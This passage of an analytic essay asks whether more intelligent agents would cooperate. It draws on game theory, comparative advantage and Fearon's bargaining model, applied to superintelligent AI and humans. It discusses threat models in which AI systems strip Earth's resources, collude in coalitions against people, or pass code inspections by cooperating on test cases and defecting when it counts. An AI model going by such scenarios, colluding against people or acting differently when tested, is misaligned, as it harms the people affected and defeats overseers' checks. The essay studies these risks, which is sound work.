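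Fox also argued that neither simple nor complex goals are likely to include human welfare by accident. An agent with a simple goal might use up things that people need, and an agent with a complex goal might want any of a vast number of arrangements of matter, very few of which would keep people alive. Cannon replies that an agent with some goals would defeat them by destroying the conditions that make them worth pursuing. For example, an agent that wants to make money needs an economy in which money buys things. This reply applies to goals that involve other people, but not to a goal like making paperclips, which requires only metal.

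Cannon's best evidence is the growing influence of the animal rights movement, which shows that a powerful group can start to care about a weaker one that poses no threat to it. But the movement's members share much of their biology with the animals they defend, and an AI may share much less with people. Cannon himself agrees with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence to emerge without careful engineering.

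### Comparative advantage

The LessWrong article also claims that benevolence is useful to an AI only while people have roughly equal power. This is too strong, because an agent that is better at everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse at everything. Economists call the principle comparative advantage. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates it with two imaginary countries, which need these hours of labour to make hot dogs and buns:

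| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If they don't trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, which takes 45 hours. Both get the food they want and work less.

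The trade works because the countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, and takes Sylvania as long as making 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and the example uses a rate of 2.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, but the same trade would save it 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. If agreeing on the deal took a minute, Freedonia would do better to make its own hot dogs. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade can produce some gain as long as the two sides' relative costs differ, but the gain may be too small to be worth the trouble of trading.

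The calculation also compares trade only with isolation. It assumes that Sylvania will keep its land and workers with or without a deal.

### Trade, seizure and rent

Suppose a weak agent owns a plot of land. A stronger agent gets nothing from the plot if it ignores the owner, 2 units if it trades with the owner, and 20 units, minus whatever the seizure uses up, if it takes the plot and works it. The stronger agent does better by trading than by ignoring the owner, but it does better still by taking the plot if the seizure uses up less than 18 units.

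Repeating the trade every year may make matters worse for the owner, because stolen land keeps producing. If the figures are yearly, the thief gains 18 units a year compared with trading, so even if it lost 100 units in the war, it would come out ahead in the sixth year. Repetition usually encourages cooperation because an agent that cheats its partner loses their future trade. It protects the owner when the thief would get only a single haul, or when trade is worth more each year than the stolen land.

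The owner may be able to offer the stronger agent a better deal than ordinary trade by renting out the plot. Suppose the plot yields 20 units in a season when the stronger agent works it, while the owner would get 6 by working it himself and trading. If the stronger agent would lose 10 units seizing the plot, seizure would leave it with 10 and the owner with none. At a rent of 8, the stronger agent gets 12 and the owner gets 8, so both do better than they would under seizure or ordinary trade.

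If seizing the plot costs only 4 units, the stronger agent will pay no more than 4 in rent. The owner is then better off than if he were robbed, but he has less than the 6 units he would have had if the stronger agent had never arrived. In this example, both parties gain from cooperating as long as seizure costs something, but the rent can't exceed that cost. If the owner needs 5 units to live, a rent of 4 isn't enough. The stronger agent might also stop paying once it had moved in, since it would then control the plot.

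### A small share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. Similarly, a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to give up a little energy to leave a gap for Earth, and would have no reason to do so if it didn't care about anything there.

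People could try to trade for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to produce more of what the machines value than the machines could produce with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live on.

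A horse owns nothing, so it depends entirely on the value of its work. The owner of the plot could live on rent even if his work were worthless, as long as nobody took his land. Yudkowsky also gives Native Americans as an example of this risk, since Europeans often had more to gain from taking their land than from trading with them.

This is a good reply to the claim that comparative advantage protects the weak. But to show that the machines would take the sunlight, Yudkowsky also needs to show that at least one of them would want nearly all of it. He argues that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI systems on harder problems makes them more tenacious. Such training may well make them more tenacious at their tasks without making them want ever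 more resources. Stockfish, a chess program he uses as an example, plays tenaciously but doesn't try to acquire more computing power.

A small amount of concern for people could make a large difference. Yudkowsky calculates that keeping everybody's body running would take about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He doesn't dispute that a machine could easily spare this much power if it wanted to, but he argues that people's survival would depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to, and very little on the size of the solar system.

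### Agents that are indifferent to a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, can express mathematically how much an agent would have to care about a place before it left that place alone. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and these actions may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total utility across all regions. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility to it.

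A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that produces resources and gives back whatever it borrowed to get started. For example, building solar panels uses energy at first but recovers it later. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and has a cheap lunch available there that uses only resources its best plan leaves spare. The agent loses nothing by taking the lunch, so at least one of its best plans includes extracting resources from the region. If those resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans include extracting them.

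The result also covers agents that care a little about what happens in the region. Let Δ*u* be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the extra resources would increase the agent's utility from the other regions by more than Δ*u*, every best plan still extracts resources from this region, even if the agent has nothing against whoever lives there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. An agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may give more weight to some regions than to others.

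Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and want it to stay that way, while the rest of the universe reads 0000. If the agent leaves their region alone, it can burn two of the bits outside it and change the other two to 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the region's four bits, it can change all four bits outside to 1s, for a score of 4. An agent indifferent to the people's region will therefore destroy it.

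Even an agent that cares about the region may not leave it alone. If it gives each 1 there a weight of 0.1, it still does best by burning all four bits. If the weight is 2, it will burn bits from elsewhere to turn the region into 1111, which isn't what the inhabitants wanted. So a powerful agent has to care about what happens in a region and also want something there that is compatible with what the inhabitants want.

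Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Waser, who expects intelligent systems to find cooperation useful, and Hall, who expects them to behave ethically in order to gain from trade. They agree that the agent will trade when trade is the easiest way to get resources, and think it's reasonable to assume that it is the easiest way while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also reject the objection that the agent could find more energy in space, because it could use that energy and Earth's as well. A critic would have to show that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yielded. They doubt this, since an average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds biomass with around 100 million joules of chemical energy.

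The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and they depend on the existence of a plan that yields more resources than it uses. If people can ensure that taking their region's resources would use more than it yields, the theorems don't apply. The agent in the model also finds the best plan without difficulty and can act in every region at once. A real machine might leave some places alone because it had better uses for its time, although a machine that could build more machines would have less reason to.

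### Rights and repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about trade. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that differ somewhat from people's, and are at least moderately powerful. Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act against it more forcefully. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would prefer peace.

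They argue that threatening to punish the AI won't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. They also doubt that giving it a right not to be shut down would help much. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting that right as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit the AI mostly by making people worse off. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. People could then, for example, give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure.

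Salib and Goldstein expect peace to come from the value of many small deals, all of which would end if either side attacked. They don't suggest a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, for example, mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5. If peace also brings future trade worth 10 to each side, mutual peace is worth 13, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

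A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect peace, but doesn't by itself create that expectation. Trade also has to be worth more as attacking becomes worth more. If the AI became so powerful that a successful attack was worth 50 to it, trade worth 10 would no longer be enough to keep peace stable, and trade would have to be worth more than 47 to the AI.

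Whether people and AI systems could keep trading depends on what people could offer. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people may remain better than AI systems at some valuable activities. Even if they don't, they may keep a comparative advantage in some work because the systems' time is more valuable spent on other work. This is most plausible if computing power is scarce. If an AI can make another copy of itself that does a day's human work for a cent's worth of electricity, it has little reason to pay a person more than a cent for the day. The person would still have a comparative advantage, but would earn too little from it to live on.

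On a LessWrong post with the same title as the article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply on behalf of the article mentioned cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards things that have not become cheaper to produce. For example, as factories make clothes more cheaply, people may spend a larger share of their income on haircuts. Human work could become a larger part of the economy in the same way. But this encourages an AI to keep the peace only if the AI itself wants what people produce, since it would lose nothing if people stopped trading with each other.

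Legal rights also need somebody to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein note that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are not human and have goals of their own. But a court can seize a corporation's assets because the state is stronger than the corporation. An AI stronger than the state would keep its contracts only as long as it wanted to. Salib and Goldstein accept that basic rights wouldn't remove every risk of catastrophic conflict, and they consider how the law might also impose duties on AI systems.

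### What conflict costs the stronger side

The prospect of conflict protects a weaker party only if it can inflict losses on the stronger one. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, and explicitly excludes much stronger ones. As the difference in power grows, the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink, and so does the bargaining range. This is why people who step on an ant-hill don't bargain with the ants. In the example of the plot, the cost of seizing it would fall towards zero, and so would the highest rent the owner could charge.

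Doubt about who would win can protect the weaker party for longer. Suppose the stronger agent has 100 units and would lose them all if it tried to seize the plot and failed. Trade would bring it 2 more units, and a successful seizure would bring it 20. If it cares only about the average result, it will prefer seizure only when the chance of success is above 85%. If it had nothing to lose, a chance above 10% would be enough. So a rich agent may leave its neighbours alone even when it would probably beat them. It may also hold back for fear of a stronger agent it has not yet met.

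But doubt can also lead to war when each side is optimistic about its own chances. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, a fight would cost each of them 10, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning all 100. Each expects 60 units from fighting, and they can't both get that much from a settlement. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may interpret the same information very differently. He also worries that an AI's power could grow quickly. A settlement that suits an AI today may not suit it next year, and people who foresee this may be tempted to attack while they can still win. He recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and a limit on how fast they improve.

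Optimists can point to nature, where strong and weak species often help each other. The forum post discussed earlier relies on such examples to argue that powerful agents mostly help, avoid or ignore each other. Cleaner fish, for instance, swim into the mouths of much larger fish to eat parasites. A large fish could swallow the cleaner, but one small meal is worth less than regular cleaning, which it can't do for itself.

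These cases show that a large difference in strength doesn't rule out cooperation. The weaker party needs to provide a service that the stronger party can't get more easily another way and that would end if the stronger party attacked. The large fish gains more from the cleaner's service than from anything it could take from the cleaner, whereas the owner of the plot has land that a stronger party would rather take. Biologists call a relationship mutualism when both species survive or reproduce better because of it. By that standard, chickens benefit greatly from people, since they are among the most numerous birds on Earth, but few people would want a superintelligent AI to treat them the way people treat chickens.

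### Coalitions that leave others out

Agents can also become powerful by joining together, and a coalition's gains may come from outsiders. Suppose two AI systems and a human population each have 30 units of energy. If the two systems work together to take the people's 30 units, use up 4 units doing so, and split the remaining 26 equally, each system gains 13. The systems have cooperated very successfully, but the people have lost all their energy.

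Goldstein describes how AI systems with different goals might learn to act together. They could begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that would benefit them all. Later they might organize for mutual protection and eventually collect taxes. They would not need to share a final goal at any stage, just as members of a trade union don't need to.

The economist Scott Sumner sees a trend of more intelligent agents being more ethical, and is cautiously hopeful that it will continue with AI. The forum post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* explains why its author finds this trend less reassuring. Part of the optimistic case is that cooperative agents will dominate the world. The post adds the example of single-celled organisms, whose cooperation produced multicellular life. But agents can cooperate closely with one another and still harm outsiders,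 as a tiger's cells do when the tiger kills a deer.

Others doubt that advanced AI systems would want partners. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent AI would want as few other superintelligences around as possible, "ideally none". Such systems would therefore have reason to distrust each other, and one of them might help people against a rival. But an agent that would rather not share may still share with anyone it can't defeat without large losses. If two powerful systems would do each other great damage in a war, both can gain by dividing the universe between them. People would get a share on the same basis only if defeating them would also bring large losses.

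Weak parties can sometimes protect themselves by being useful allies. Suppose two AI systems each have 40% of the world's military strength, people have 20%, and any side with at least 55% is certain to win. The two systems together could defeat people, but either could also defeat the other with people's help. If the systems planned to split everything equally, people could keep 30% and offer one system 70% to change sides. Each system would have to worry that the other might accept.

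If the systems grow until they have 49% each and people have only 2%, this protection disappears. People and one system together would have 51%, which isn't enough to win, so neither system would need people as an ally. People would then have to hope that at least one system cared about them. That system might not have to give up much to protect them. If the other had no special interest in Earth, the first could probably persuade it to leave Earth its sunlight in return for a little more of the rest of the Sun's light, since Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion.

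## What greater intelligence adds when there is something to gain

If two AI systems could both gain from a deal over Earth's sunlight, they would still have to think of the deal, believe what they told each other and trust each other to keep it. Greater intelligence can help with all three.

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities agents need to cooperate into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as laws and norms. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind her. She would let them pass if she could be sure none of them would take the space. Everybody can see that this plan is better, but the other drivers can't make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others can rely on being carried out.

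### Finding better plans

Often nobody has thought of the best plan. Suppose a woman would pay $6 a day to avoid cooking and $2 to avoid cleaning, while her flatmate would pay $2 to avoid cooking and $6 to avoid cleaning. If they split both chores equally, each does work they would pay $4 a day to avoid. If he does all the cooking and she does all the cleaning, that drops to $2 each.

With two chores, almost anyone could work this out. With 20 chores there are more than a million ways to assign them, and the flatmates may miss the best one if the chores affect each other, for example if whoever cooks would also rather do the shopping. More intelligent flatmates would be more likely to find it. Each would also be better at guessing what the other dislikes, though the same skill would help them guess how bad a deal the other would accept.

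### Foreseeing retaliation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Two players who meet only once both defect. Now suppose that after each round they play another with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

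If both keep cooperating, each expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The players can therefore sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, they play an average of only two rounds.

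The payoffs alone determine this threshold. If cheating a cooperator yielded 9 instead of 5, the probability of another round would have to be at least 0.75, and if it yielded 21, at least 0.9. Intelligence affects whether a player understands its position. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection only 14, so a player who defects because it doesn't foresee the retaliation ends up 16 worse off. Waser's thief makes this kind of miscalculation. But when δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so a player who foresees the future perfectly will cheat.

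The calculation also assumes that the victim always notices cheating. Suppose the victim discovers each act of cheating with probability *q* and otherwise keeps cooperating. The threshold then becomes 1/(1 + *q*), so if half of all cheating goes unnoticed, the probability of another round must be at least two thirds. Greater intelligence helps the victim notice cheating but also helps the cheat hide it, so its effect on the threshold depends only on how intelligent they are relative to each other.

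Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is only one possible outcome. A player who expects the other always to defect does best by always defecting too. Rasmusen (1992) argues in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that in an infinitely repeated game, almost any behaviour over a limited number of rounds is consistent with players who reason correctly.

Foresight can even destroy cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future trade to lose, so both will defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow this reasoning get 10 each, while two who never think of it might get 30 each. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) shows that players can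 escape this result if they can commit themselves to some of their strategies before the first round.

Repetition also fails to protect an agent that might not survive the first betrayal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to live as neighbours for a long time wouldn't deter either of them, because the one who was shot would be dead and couldn't retaliate.

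### Programs that read each other

Computer programs may be able to cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they can read each other's code. Suppose each player writes a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

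The simplest cooperative program compares the other player's code with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites four earlier works that describe this program, the first from 1984, although the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" only in 2004.

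Such programs are very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one will defect against a copy of itself whose code has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change the copy's behavior. A program could instead simulate the other to see what it does, but if both try this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and they may never finish.

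*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof to avoid both problems. Its programs can cooperate with others whose code is different, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program of this kind called DupocBot, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

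When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of this exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this if-then claim from DupocBot's code. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that a short enough proof of cooperation exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

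A program's payoff depends on what it does when its search for a proof fails, as well as on how well it searches. Duclaux and colleagues also consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. Because the rules of proof treat the two words alike, the programs must make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, even though both search equally hard.

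These results assume that each program can read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also examine programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change how their programs act without the other noticing, then reading the code achieves nothing, and the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, a player might test a program on 100 cases before trusting it. If the program can tell these cases from the real encounter, it can cooperate in all 100 and then defect in the real one.

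In these experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model of evolution, where programs that earn more become more common. This is good evidence that being able to inspect each other can help agents cooperate, but it doesn't show whether more transparency always helps. Intelligence helps the inspector understand the code, and it also helps anyone trying to pass the inspection dishonestly.

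### The commitment folk theorem

Computer code is only one way to make a conditional commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. If both hire flexible lawyers, each spouse gets a payoff of 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer makes the other lawyer aggressive too, and gets 1.

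Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops both promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. A shop's advertisement, for example, would have to state a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might publish.

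"A Commitment Folk Theorem" (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that for every two-player game with a finite number of strategies, there is a set of voluntary commitments that lets the players reach any average payoffs some joint plan would give them, as long as each gets at least its security level. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For every such pair of payoffs, the players can choose commitments from this set that produce it, and neither would gain by changing only its own commitment.

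Some of these payoffs require a lottery. Suppose two players each get 2 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average. They can do the same without a third party by each writing 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, after agreeing that one player wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they don't. A player who picks at random has an even chance, whatever the other writes.

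The security levels are the theorem's main limit. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is possible. But commitments can't make a deal attractive to an agent that can do better alone, such as a player who could take the other's goods.

A security level can also be much lower than what an agent would get if others left it alone. In the earlier example, the man could break his neighbour's window, so she can't guarantee herself more than −5. Commitments can therefore also sustain a deal in which she pays him 4 not to break it.

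The theorem also doesn't predict which outcome the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think people will probably manage this if they can talk beforehand, and will probably fail if they can't.

### Why rational agents still fight

If fighting uses up something of value, two agents that can divide what they are fighting over usually have a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why wars happen anyway. Each side's expectation of gaining from a war doesn't explain it, because both could gain more by agreeing to the likely result in advance and avoiding the losses. He concludes that rational leaders fight mainly because they have private information they can't reliably share, or because they can't trust each other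 to keep an agreement.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth $100 million. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the first country $20 million. The first country doesn't know whether a war would cost the second $5 million or $45 million, and the two are equally likely. The first country makes a single demand, and the second can accept it or fight.

If war would cost the second country $5 million, fighting is worth $45 million to it, so it will accept a demand for up to $55 million. If war would cost it $45 million, it will accept a demand for up to $95 million. The first country can therefore demand $55 million and be sure of getting it. If it demands $95 million instead, it has a 50% chance of getting that and a 50% chance of a war worth $30 million to it, for an average of $62.5 million. The larger demand is better for it on average, even though a war would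 leave both countries worse off than a settlement would.

The second country can't solve the problem by announcing that a war would do it little harm, because it would say the same if a war would do it great harm. In Fearon's account of July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster and discounted the warning. A country can make its words more believable by mobilizing troops or taking some other costly step, but such steps can themselves lead to war.

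Military secrets can also prevent a compromise. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew more about both armies, and sharing what it knew with Russia might have led to a compromise. But Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

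A critical reply, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it, and that chance therefore plays a large part in whether a particular dispute ends in war. In the example of the two countries, the first country makes the same demand in either case, and whether war follows depends on a fact it doesn't know.

Agents that could prove their private facts would avoid many of these wars. If the second country could prove that a war would cost it only $5 million, the first would reduce its demand to about $55 million. If the second country offered no proof, the first could infer that a war would cost it $45 million, and safely demand about $95 million. The first country would then average about $75 million and never have to fight.

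Commitments alone are not enough for this. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, conditional commitments can only produce outcomes in which no player would gain by misrepresenting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that let players reveal their information only on certain conditions, and proves that under some assumptions these can remove the losses that secrecy causes. For example, Japan might have shown its plans to a Russian machine that was guaranteed to use them only to calculate a settlement and then erase them.

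Choosing a commitment can itself convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't communicate, their best chance of meeting at the treasure is two thirds. Now suppose each can choose between two devices that decide where they go. The first always sends its owner home. The second sends its owner to the other person's home if that person chose the first device, and otherwise to the third place. If each person chooses the first device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet at the treasure.

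Two countries can end up at war because they can't commit to a deal, even if neither has secrets. Suppose a mine will produce $100 million a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would get all of it. Country B has a 70% chance of winning now, but country A is growing, and from next year B's chance will be 10%. A war would cost each side $50 million.

If B fights now, it expects $650 million and A expects $250 million. Both would do better if B received 70% of the output every year, which would give B $700 million and A $300 million. But A has no reason to keep giving B that share after the first year, because B could then expect only $40 million from a war and would have to accept little more. Even if A gives B all of the first year's output, B can count on only about $140 million in total. So B attacks now, although both countries understand the situation perfectly. Goldstein expects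 shifts in power to cause similar problems between people and AI.

Fearon mentions that A might avoid the war by giving up some of its growing strength. If A were an AI system, it might also be able to change its own code to guarantee that it keeps the promise, which a country can't do. But B would still need to understand the new code and be sure that A could not change it back.

### Commitments that clash

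The most optimistic view is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Allan Dafoe calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which quotes the term, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give three causes of conflicts that hurt everyone involved: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. Separately, conflict-seeking preferences can make fighting more attractive.

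Agents that can prove private facts and make binding commitments should avoid most conflicts caused by secrecy or broken promises. They can still miscoordinate by committing to different settlements, even when they know everything about each other's situation.

The hot-dog vendors from an earlier section show how this happens. Without an agreement, they earn $300 and $100 a day. A fair coin toss for the beach would give them $420 and $140 on average, while the egalitarian rule would give them $360 and $160. Suppose the first vendor builds a machine that will sign only an agreement to toss the coin, and the second builds one that will sign only the egalitarian agreement. Even if both machines work as designed, they will not reach an agreement, and the vendors will still earn $300 and $100.

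Each vendor took a reasonable risk. If the first vendor's machine accepts only the coin toss and the second's accepts either agreement, the first vendor gets the coin toss. So one vendor's flexibility gives the other a reason to be inflexible, and each wants to commit first. If one clearly does, the other can give in and both gain. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, they can end up in a conflict neither wanted.

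Better prediction doesn't reliably solve this. If the first vendor can predict that the second will give in, she has more reason to be stubborn. If each predicts that the other will give in, at least one is wrong. The vendors also can't reason their way to a single fair rule, because there are sensible arguments for both Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule.

Intelligent agents would probably foresee this danger and could prepare for it. The vendors might build machines that toss a coin between the two rules whenever they disagree, which would give them averages of $390 and $150. A vendor confident of getting her own rule would still have some reason to refuse, and the vendors could also disagree about the odds of the new coin toss. Clashes like this will probably become rarer as agents become more intelligent, since everyone loses from them, but the commitment folk theorem does not rule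 them out.

### How greater intelligence can reduce cooperation

A more intelligent agent may simply need others less. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the first player learns to make most of what it used to buy, so that it gets 2.5 instead of 1 in each round after cooperation breaks down. Retaliation now hurts it less. The probability of another round would have to be at least

(5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8

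to keep it honest, compared with 0.5 before. If it can get more than 3 on its own, it has nothing to gain from cooperating, however many rounds lie ahead.

Intelligence can also make threats more believable. Dafoe and his co-authors warn that some of the abilities agents use to cooperate are closely related to those they use to coerce. The man who threatens to break his neighbour's window would lose 1 by breaking it, so he has no reason to go ahead if she refuses to pay. If he can hand the decision to a machine programmed to carry out the threat, and she can read its code, the threat becomes credible.

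She can defend herself by committing first to ignore all threats, because a threat that can't change her behaviour is useless to him. But if they both commit at the same moment, he breaks the window, and both end up worse off than if neither could commit.

The order in which agents gain abilities may matter as much as how strong those abilities become. The introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that when several powerful AI systems are first emerging, competition may make it risky for them to adopt technologies that would help them cooperate. Clifton and his co-authors also mention fundamental computational obstacles to proving facts and making credible commitments. Omohundro expects rival machines to make themselves too complicated for others to understand easily, which would also make them hard to trust.

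Suppose two AI systems share resources worth 100 equally, and a war would cost each of them 10. If whichever attacks first has a 55% chance of winning everything, a surprise attack is worth 45 to it, less than the 50 it already has, so neither attacks. They then decide to let each other read their code so that they can make binding promises. Each discovers weaknesses in the other, and the chance of winning with a surprise attack rises to 70%. An attack is now worth 60, so both systems have a reason to strike before the promises take effect. If both attack at once, with even odds, each can expect only 40.

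Fearon calculates that no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined costs of war. In this example, a system wins 70% of the time if it strikes first and 30% if its opponent does. That advantage is worth 40, and the combined costs are only 20.

He doubts that countries have often been in such an extreme position. European leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons for years before 1914, and they didn't reason as if attacking were always best. He thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of stable settlements. This is a good reason not to expect constant surprise attacks between countries, but new AI systems would have no history of peace to reassure them.

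The two systems could reduce the danger by letting a third machine read both programs and report only whether each would keep its promises, or by building a single agent to act for both. Either way, they would need enough trust to last until the solution was working.

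## Whether intelligent agents would come to share one goal

Two AI systems with different goals could end up serving one goal if they built a single agent to act for both and agreed on what it should want. Some writers expect goals to converge in similar ways much more widely. Intelligent agents might reason their way to one goal, rewrite their own goals to become better partners, merge by agreement, or face competition that only agents with certain goals survive.

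### Waser's argument from foresight

Omohundro predicted that AI systems would pursue resources like "human sociopaths" unless their designers gave them goals to the contrary. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) repeats his 2008 reply that an agent with enough foresight will see that it can ignore others' interests only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He offers human beings as proof, since they are intelligent and mostly cooperate.

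Fox and Shulman object that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to fear the villagers. Waser answers that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so even an AI that nobody could threaten would eventually find it worthwhile to be sociable. But diverse skills don't require diverse goals. A drug company gains by employing both chemists and statisticians, but not by employing people who want its drugs to fail. Similarly, a powerful paperclip maximizer could build a hundred machines that reason in different ways and all want paperclips.

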